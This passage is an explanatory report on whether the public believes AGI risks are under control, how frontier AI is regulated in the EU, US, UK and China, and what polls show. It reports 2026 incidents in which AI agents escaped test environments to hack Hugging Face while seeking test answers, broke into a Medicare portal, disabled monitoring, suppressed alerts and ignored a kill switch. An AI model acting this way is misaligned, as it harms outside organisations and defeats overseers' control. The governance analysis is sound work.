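# Who people think is managing the risks of AGI, and how public awareness shapes AI governance

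## The belief that responsible people are in charge

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions vary. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), for example, uses the term for technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend.

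Some people who write about AI safety think most of the public wrongly assumes that competent, responsible adults have the risks of AGI under control, and so asks nothing of governments or companies. In their view, perceived oversight (the amount that a member of the public believes exists) is much greater than actual oversight (the powers, duties and checks that outsiders hold over frontier developers, and how they use them). This claim about what people believe could easily be wrong. People fail to act on risks for many reasons, and trust in whoever is handling them is only one.

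### Why researchers disagree about loss of control

Developers train today's models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training strengthens whatever earned good ratings. In *Superalignment*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects this method to fail on AI that is smarter than its raters. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, the rater cannot tell whether the code hides a security hole, so training cannot penalise it. He also argues that long trial-and-error training on a task such as making money may teach a model to lie or seek power because doing so helps with the task. If AI takes over AI research, he adds, systems might go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year, which leaves little time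 to find and fix failures. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, counts loss of control to AI among the existential risks, meaning extinction or an equally permanent disempowerment of humanity.

Critics dispute different steps of Aschenbrenner's argument. Lee (2024), in *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, does not expect the rapid takeoff to happen this decade, and perhaps not ever. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are costly. Its evidence includes a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most use simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Slow adoption would give society time to correct errors, but this argument applies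 less to a developer's internal use of its newest model, where Aschenbrenner's acceleration would begin.

An exchange from 2021 puts numbers on the disagreement. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had written a report on whether power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the scenario into six steps, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

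0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The factors stand for these events, in order: it becomes feasible to build the dangerous kind of system; there are strong incentives to build it; safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones; some deployed systems seek power and do damage on the order of a trillion dollars; this continues until humanity permanently loses power; and that loss is a catastrophe.

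Aschenbrenner (2021), one of the reviewers, kept three of the factors in *Alignment report reviewer questions* and lowered the other three, putting feasibility at 0.25, permanent loss of power at 0.20 and catastrophe at 0.50. His product was about 0.5 per cent, a tenth of Carlsmith's. He reasoned that rival nations and rival AI systems would keep a rogue system in check, and that society would be "very risk-averse and safety-oriented", as when authorities halted the Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects. Carlsmith answered that competition among AI systems need not help people, just as constant competition among humans has not made chimpanzees better off.

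### Where the claim comes from

In March 2023, nineteen months after his review, Aschenbrenner published *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* on his website, For Our Posterity, warning that nobody had the problem in hand. He began by saying that, from a distance, plenty of people seem to be working on it, because everyone online is worrying about AI risk and a well-funded movement has made it a main cause. He wrote that he had thought so too until he saw the field up close. His 2021 review only partly supports this account. In it he was confident that society would catch and correct a dangerous system, which is different from believing that alignment research had enough staff.

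His best-known figure, from early 2023, compares about 300 alignment researchers with 100,000 people working on AI capabilities across the whole field. The 300 was someone else's estimate, which he called plausible "if we're counting generously". The 100,000 was his own guess, scaled up from the 30,000 people who attended a single machine-learning conference in 2021. His figures for individual companies were rougher and varied widely, and none matched the ratio for the field. He put about 7 people on the relevant team at OpenAI, out of about 400 staff, and perhaps 20 to 30 on alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) at Anthropic, out of somewhat over 100.

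The figure of 300 is also out of date. 80,000 Hours now estimates that "a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth, because the 300 were full-time technical researchers and the newer estimate has no such limit. Still, a few thousand is a small number for a problem of this supposed size, as 80,000 Hours says.

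Aschenbrenner objected to the research itself as well as to how few people were doing it. After reading it, he thought very little of it addressed the central problem of how to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. As he saw it, developers planned to stretch current methods as far as they would go and then get AI to help with the rest. He thought that might work, but found it embarrassing that there was no better plan. He still considered alignment solvable, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at roughly 5 per cent over 20 years. He also expected the public's complacency to end, with people reacting late but strongly, as they had to Covid between February and March 2020. People who repeat his title tend to leave out these more optimistic views.

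Aschenbrenner repeated the complaint in his 2024 series, but with a different target. In the closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he recalled a child's view of the world, in which heroic scientists, capable military men and calm leaders step in when things get serious. He wrote that his scariest realisation was that "there is no crack team coming to handle this", and guessed that a few hundred people in the world understood what was about to happen. Tech Newsday (2024) put the crack-team line in a headline and noted that Aschenbrenner had by then founded an AI investment firm. Elsewhere in the series, however, Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he believed no startup could handle superintelligence.

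The phrase "adults in the room" often accompanies this claim, but one prominent use of it has a different meaning. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?*, a 2025 forum post, is a planning exercise and does not discuss what the public believes. Its writer describes adults as a child imagines them, calm, competent by any standard, and indifferent to whether they get to be heroes, and says explicitly that they don't represent any real population. The exercise is to work out what such people would know before advanced AI arrives, such as which actions are hard to reverse or how the US and Chinese governments are likely to behave.

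None of these writers measured how many people held the belief they were attacking. *AGI in sight*, another statement of the insider's view, reports that people "reliably get surprised" to hear that AGI is close and humanity is losing. That would also surprise someone who had never thought about AGI, so it doesn't show that people believed responsible people were in charge. Aschenbrenner's evidence was his own experience and the people he met, and in 2023 he was writing for readers whose social media feeds were full of AI risk. Those readers may well have overestimated the size of the field, but most of the public doesn't see that much about AI risk.

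### Five beliefs inside one claim

"Responsible people have it under control" sounds like one belief. It contains at least five, and each can be true or false whatever the others are:

- Binding rules exist. The law makes frontier developers meet safety requirements, and somebody enforces it.
- The people in charge are competent. The executives, researchers and officials who decide things know what they are doing.
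- They put safety first. When safety costs them money or time, they pay.
- A technical solution exists or is on the way. Researchers can keep very capable AI under control, or will be able to by the time it matters.
- Enough other people are paying attention. Someone would notice trouble and raise the alarm.

The belief that responsible people are in charge combines several claims, which need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check whether a law exists by looking up the statute. People's track records show whether they are competent, and a company shows its priorities when it has to choose between a launch date and a safety test. Whether a solution to the risks of AGI is coming is a scientific question on which the best-informed people disagree.

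People can believe that a company takes the risks of AI seriously without believing that its plan will work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, which aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed this as a real commitment of resources but was deeply sceptical that the plan would work. Lee recounts that both leaders of the team left in May 2024 and that OpenAI disbanded it shortly afterwards. A newspaper reader who saw the first announcement but missed the news of the team's end would have had decent grounds for thinking that a serious team was working on the problem, but that belief would have been about a year out of date.

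*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that no team, however good, could use anything like modern methods to build a superintelligence without catastrophe. Someone who accepts this argument would not be reassured to hear that the engineers are brilliant and well-meaning. The page also argues, separately, that today's companies lack competence and seriousness.

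A person can feel at ease without holding all five beliefs. Someone convinced that a solution is nearly ready has little reason to care whether the law requires one, and someone who thinks the law is strict may never wonder about the executives. So a survey showing that most people distrust AI companies does not by itself refute the claim, because those people may be relying on a regulator.

### Three look-alikes

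Three other states of mind lead to the same inaction. A person may think the risk isn't real, may never have thought about it, or may believe that the danger is real and nobody is managing it, but that nothing can be done.

Four hypothetical people have never written to a politician, joined a protest or given money over AI. A pharmacist assumes that a powerful AI model goes through something like a drug trial before release. A retired engineer has read a lot about AGI and considers it sales talk. A bus driver uses a chatbot to write letters and has never thought about who controls future AI. A student expects AI to escape human control and thinks the companies are reckless and the governments useless, but sees no point in doing anything about it. A pollster asks each of them whether someone is managing the risks of advanced AI, and then asks them to suppose that a new model needs no official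 approval.

| Respondent | "Is someone managing the risks?" | Reaction if no approval is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Yes | Surprise, and perhaps a wish for rules |
| Retired engineer | Probably yes, since there is little to manage | None |
| Bus driver | A guess, in either direction | An opinion made up there and then |
| Student | No | No surprise at all |

Up to three of the four may say yes, but only the pharmacist holds the belief that AI safety writers complain about. She is also the only one who might change her mind on learning that the approval is missing. The engineer needs an argument about whether AGI is possible, and the student needs a reason to think that action would achieve something. The student also shows why distrust differs from political pressure, since the poll counts him as alarmed but he will never contact a politician.

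Real people don't fit these cases so neatly. The engineer may also assume that regulators exist, and the pharmacist may have barely thought about the risk. To tell the cases apart, a survey has to ask separately whether respondents have thought about the risk, believe it is real, think someone is handling it, and think anything would help.

### What a poll can show

Polls estimate the views of millions of people from the answers of about a thousand, so their results vary by chance. For a random sample of n people, the usual margin of error is roughly 1/√n, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 respondents and 10 points for a subgroup of 100. Both polls in a comparison have this error, so a 3-point shift between two samples of 1,000 may be due to chance. The margin of error accounts only for chance, not for the ways that volunteers recruited online may differ from everyone else.

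The wording of a question can change a poll's result substantially. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, so asking "Do you agree that experts are working to keep AI safe?" makes a yes more likely. Asking "Who, if anyone, makes sure that AI is safe?" makes it easy to answer "nobody". The wording also determines which belief a poll measures. Asking whether the government should regulate AI measures what respondents want, not whether they think it already does so. Asking whether they trust companies to develop AI responsibly combines competence with priorities, so a "no" could mean that they think the companies are incompetent or greedy.

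Some people form an opinion only when an interviewer asks for one. When survey researchers have asked about fictitious laws, a sizeable share of respondents have given an opinion anyway. This is likely to happen with questions about the oversight of AGI, since so many respondents have given the subject little thought. Offering an explicit "don't know" option removes some of these invented answers, and asking the same people again a few weeks later exposes others, because the answers change.

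Respondents who say that someone is in charge but cannot name the body responsible may still sincerely believe it. Many people trust their tap water enough to drink it but could not name the agency that tests it. A better follow-up than asking for a name is to ask what the respondent thinks would happen if a company tried to release a dangerous model, and who would stop it.

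## How much oversight of frontier AI exists

By December 2026 the European Union and California had binding rules for frontier developers, and New York's were due to take effect in January. The US federal government relied on voluntary commitments, and Britain relied on companies' willingness to let a government institute test their models. China regulates the AI services that companies offer to its public. In Europe and the United States, no frontier model needs official approval before release. Most of the rules concern models that companies put on the market, but the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 happened while companies were training or testing models internally.

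### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the agents were looking for the answers to a test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that by OpenAI's own account it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July and has since called it a "warning shot". On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during security tests, because a configuration mistake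 had left the test environments connected to the internet. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that by October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was also citing incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations.

### What each government can do

The table covers powers specific to AI unless it says otherwise. Ordinary criminal and consumer law applies as well.

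| Jurisdiction | Who must be told of a danger? | Who may inspect a model? | Who can stop a release or training run? | Maximum penalty | Used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission's AI Office, after a serious incident | The AI Office | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, but has no clear power over training | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information; no reported fine |
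| US federal government | Nobody | The government, if the company agrees; an auditor the company hires | Nobody outside the company | None | Consumer-protection inquiry under general law; first accord deadlines fall on 31 December |
| California | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can subpoena records | A court, under general law | $1 million per violation | Subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI, under general law |
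| New York, from January 2027 | The state, within 72 hours | Nobody routinely | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not yet in force |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | AI Security Institute, if the company agrees | Nobody | None | Yes, for tests before release |
| China | The internet regulator, after a serious cybersecurity incident | Regulators, for services offered to the public | Regulators can block or suspend a public service | Suspension, plus fines under other laws | Yes, for public chatbots |

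Illinois also has a law, which will require audits from 2028.

### The European Union

The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must address several kinds of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the model withdrawn.

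For a large developer, the maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be €1.5 billion on a turnover of €50 billion. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber big fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its owner could prove compliance might hurt more than a fine.

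So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. More than 30 other companies received requests about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers fall short, the Office can evaluate a model itself. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, which ones had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since.

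ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports an interview in which Virkkunen said the companies had sent incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, a problem that no reporting requirement can fix.

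Companies must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the Act also leaves some doubt about how serious an incident has to be. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The AI Office knew about the incident anyway and was in contact with the company.

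A bigger dispute is whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If that reading holds, the Commission can punish a company for an escape but has little power to inspect the test environment beforehand.

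Much of the system also depends on what companies choose to tell regulators. In November, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they asked for staff and tools to check those declarations and for the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Ordinary citizens can contribute little because the AI Office's public complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models. Employees and contractors can still report violations anonymously, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider.

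Many large developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

### The US federal government

In the United States, no federal law sets safety requirements for frontier models. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine them before release. On 29 September, President Trump and senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a light regulatory approach, and Trump called it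 "self-policing".

Under the accord, each company commits to four layers of control. It monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board then receives the results and makes sure the problems are fixed. This structure is sensible, and a company that followed it closely might well have caught the July breach earlier. But the accord is not a law, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing.

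Most of this was still a plan in early December. The White House met the companies on 3 December and announced the following deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have had a board committee review their compliance by the same date. The White House named no penalty for missing a deadline.

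Federal agencies can still apply general laws to AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over possible dangers to consumers. According to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, this is the first official US enforcement action to deal with rogue AI agents. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027. Its announced task is coordination, and it does not license models.

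### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within the time limits in the table, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require a kill switch or a fixed testing regime, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

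Unlike most rules elsewhere, SB 53 also covers some of what companies do with models before releasing them. Large developers must give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The public cannot get these summaries or the incident reports through public-records requests, according to the legislative digest published by the law firm Sidley. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual reports on incidents by January 2027.

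The state's main AI safety law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. As enacted in 2025, the definition covers harm from a catastrophic event, and a loss of control or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was reported hurt when an agent broke into Hugging Face's computers, so whether OpenAI had to report the breach probably depends on the deception category.

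This may help explain why California's case against OpenAI leads with older laws. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered the state's subpoenas mostly with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed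 technical and independent reports.

Iowa's attorney general leads a group of 15 states that want information from OpenAI about the breach. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agreed, it would in effect halt the company's training runs, which no US AI statute lets an official do directly.

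New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it makes large developers publish their safety plans, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under both laws, officials mostly read what developers write about themselves. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would address this weakness.

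### Britain and China

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has some of the best technical staff of any government body in this field. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the public could use them. But companies give the institute access by agreement, and it cannot demand a model, block a release or fine anyone. People who hear that government experts test new AI models could easily assume that those experts can also block their release.

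Chinese regulators can block AI services from being offered to the public. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Regulators can also order changes to a service or suspend it. Registration has become routine for public chatbots, so Chinese officials have used their powers far more often than Western regulators have used theirs. However, the assessments deal largely with content, such as politically forbidden material, discrimination and privacy. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't cover a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

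### What companies promise

Frontier developers have written their own safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In each, the company lists dangerous abilities, tests its models for them and commits to safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. The company usually runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

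OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises safeguards before releasing one. A Critical model could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI promises safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, but still began to release a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

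In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. It replaced that policy in February 2026 and removed the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company could leave the lead to less careful ones. But outsiders who had relied on the pledge had no way to stop Anthropic from removing it.

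Some outsiders can now enforce parts of these frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California is also using consumer law against OpenAI, arguing in part that the company failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Enforcement gives companies reason both to keep their commitments and to commit to less.

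### How the Medicare breach came to light

An Australian case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, shows how long news of an incident can take to reach anyone with the power to act. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline, based mainly on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament on 23 November.

On 18 June, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files. The date in the government's documents is 19 June because it was already early morning in Australia.

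By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. The company had begun reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, and the team found the breach during that review.

On 10 September, after another 29 days, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it that day.

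**11 to 15 September.** Staff found the email in a routine check about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline.

On 19 September, nine days after the email, the offices of the prime minister and other ministers learned of the breach. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had opened early that year, found out the same day, just after a ministerial adviser suggested getting some advice to the institute "as we will get asked when they were advised".

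The damage was small. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had opened patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long". A taskforce is examining whether anyone broke the law, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

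Most of the delay came before OpenAI wrote the email, and the largest part came before the company knew that anything had happened. A strict deadline would have shortened only the time after OpenAI found out. California's 15-day limit, for instance, starts when a developer discovers an incident. It would have saved about two weeks out of 83 days, and only if the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, which it probably didn't. The government was also slow. In its email, OpenAI asked for attention to a security flaw, and the agency treated the incident as one, rating it low in impact. Nobody had arranged for a warning about an AI agent to go straight to the people responsible for AI.

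### Evidence that people are managing the risk

OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself and reported it to the agency, which had not noticed it. The same review led OpenAI to notify other organisations. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company has also promised better isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and more resources to intervene when agents misbehave.

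Two outside research groups published reports on the Hugging Face breach in August 2026: METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. These groups have the expertise to challenge a company's account but no right to demand its records, so they depend on access that the company can refuse.

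Companies have also given up time and money for safety. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. In September, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training and other tool-using work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that a rogue agent had also failed to respond to a kill switch. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

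These decisions are good evidence that developers don't always put speed first, because shelving a flagship model costs far more than publishing a blog post about responsibility. But each company decided when to stop and can decide when to start again. Most of the pauses also followed an incident rather than a warning from a test, so they are better evidence that developers respond to problems than that developers can prevent them.

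### Which of the five beliefs are true

The belief that responsible people have AI under control combined five claims, and the record of 2026 supports some of them better than others.

- **Binding rules exist: partly true.** They exist in the EU, California and China, with New York soon to follow. American federal oversight is voluntary, and neither the EU nor California had reported a fine under its new AI law. Anyone who imagines something like a drug trial before each release is wrong about Europe and the United States.
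- **The people in charge are competent: partly true.** OpenAI's staff managed to trace one small intrusion among billions of agent runs. They also missed it for almost two months, and by the company's own account they learned of the Hugging Face attack from its victim.
- **They put safety first: partly true.** Companies have paused training and withheld a model at real cost. Anthropic also removed its promise to pause, partly because of competition, and OpenAI kept testing dangerous models in an environment that failed to contain them.
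- **A technical solution exists or is on the way: false for the present, and unknown for the future.** In October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press. Researchers may still solve the problem, but developers can't yet reliably control the models they have.
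- **Enough other people are paying attention: partly true.** Since July, state attorneys general, the FTC, the European Commission and the Australian government have all opened inquiries. But the Commission learned of some incidents from the press, and Australian officials knew nothing about the Medicare breach until OpenAI told them.

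## What the public knows and fears about advanced AI

Most Americans worry about AI, but only a minority see a high risk of catastrophe, and in early 2026 AI ranked well below most other political issues. Pollsters measure awareness, concern and salience separately. Awareness is whether people have heard of AGI, superintelligence or the companies trying to build them. Concern is how likely and how bad people think the harms are. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, donate, protest or contact officials, and it can be low even when concern is high, as when someone very worried about AI chooses a candidate because of fuel prices.

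Most of the detailed surveys are American, and the United States isn't typical. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data from the Stanford University institute HAI, includes a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Across those countries, 59 per cent said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 per cent said these products made them nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally more nervous and less excited than people elsewhere.

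### What people have heard of

The share of US adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 47 per cent in 2025, according to Pew Research Center surveys reported by Stanford HAI. The 2025 share was 62 per cent among people under 30 and 32 per cent among those aged 65 and over.

People who have heard of AI may not have heard of AGI, though, and the large surveys seldom mention AGI or superintelligence by name. What people know about the companies is an indirect clue. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents data from a Morning Consult poll that asked Americans in March and April 2026 how far they trusted various AI brands. The share who said they didn't know or had no opinion was 44 per cent for OpenAI, 73 per cent for Anthropic and 80 per cent for xAI. Some of these people had probably heard of the companies without forming an opinion. Still, someone with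 no view of Anthropic is unlikely to know that it expects to build AI more capable than any human.

People appear better informed when they rate their own knowledge. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey run with Bentley University, 70 per cent called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, found that only 45 per cent felt they knew a great deal or a good amount. Another 34 per cent chose "just some" and 19 per cent "hardly anything". The different answer options probably explain most of the gap, because someone who tells Gallup they are "somewhat knowledgeable" may well tell Quinnipiac they know "just some".

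In the Quinnipiac poll, people who said they knew more about AI were more worried about it. Half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group had only about 200 people, so its margin of error is roughly 7 points, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

People can misjudge how much they know about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, scored respondents' knowledge and also asked how expert they felt. High scorers were more sceptical of advanced AI and more supportive of heavy regulation. Low scorers also had concerns, but were more willing to take guidance from the companies that make the technology. Surprisingly, frequent users and self-described experts held views closer to those of the low scorers. These findings don't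 contradict the Quinnipiac result, because a person can be very worried and still want the companies involved.

### Experts expect faster progress and less harm

The public and AI experts disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether it will do good, and the two disagreements run in opposite directions.

Stanford HAI draws on two sets of surveys. In the first, from 2024, Pew questioned 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, defined as people whose work relates to AI and who had recently written for or presented at AI conferences. Of the experts, 73 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23 per cent of the public. The gap was about as wide for the economy (69 against 21 per cent) and slightly narrower for medical care (84 against 44 per cent). Both groups were pessimistic about elections and personal relationships.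 Pew's experts are a much broader group than the people who warn about AGI, and many of them earn a living from AI, so their optimism doesn't settle who is right.

The second set comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks experts and members of the public for numerical forecasts. On questions about what AI will be able to do, the two groups agreed in 9 per cent of cases. Where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71 per cent of the time. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10 per cent. (The Stanford report's summary gives the expert figure as 80 per cent, but this looks like a misprint, because the main text gives 18 and a gap of about 8 points.) The gap was much larger on whether AI will have transformed society by 2040, with experts putting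 the chance 30 points higher. In some cases the public expected more than the experts did. For instance, they thought AI was more likely to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics.

Much of the public's worry is therefore about a technology that people expect to advance fairly slowly. Someone with this view could be upset about chatbots in schools and layoffs in offices, yet see controlling superintelligence as a problem for the next generation. They would see it that way because they don't expect AGI soon, rather than because they trust anyone to handle it.

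### How concern has changed

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June. It found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and has barely changed since.

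Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a sharp increase in the share of Americans who are angry about AI. It also reports that worry was nearly as common among daily users (48 per cent) as among Americans overall (50 per cent).

| Pollster | Response | Earlier results | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center (2026) | More concerned than excited | 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Aug 2023), 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June) |
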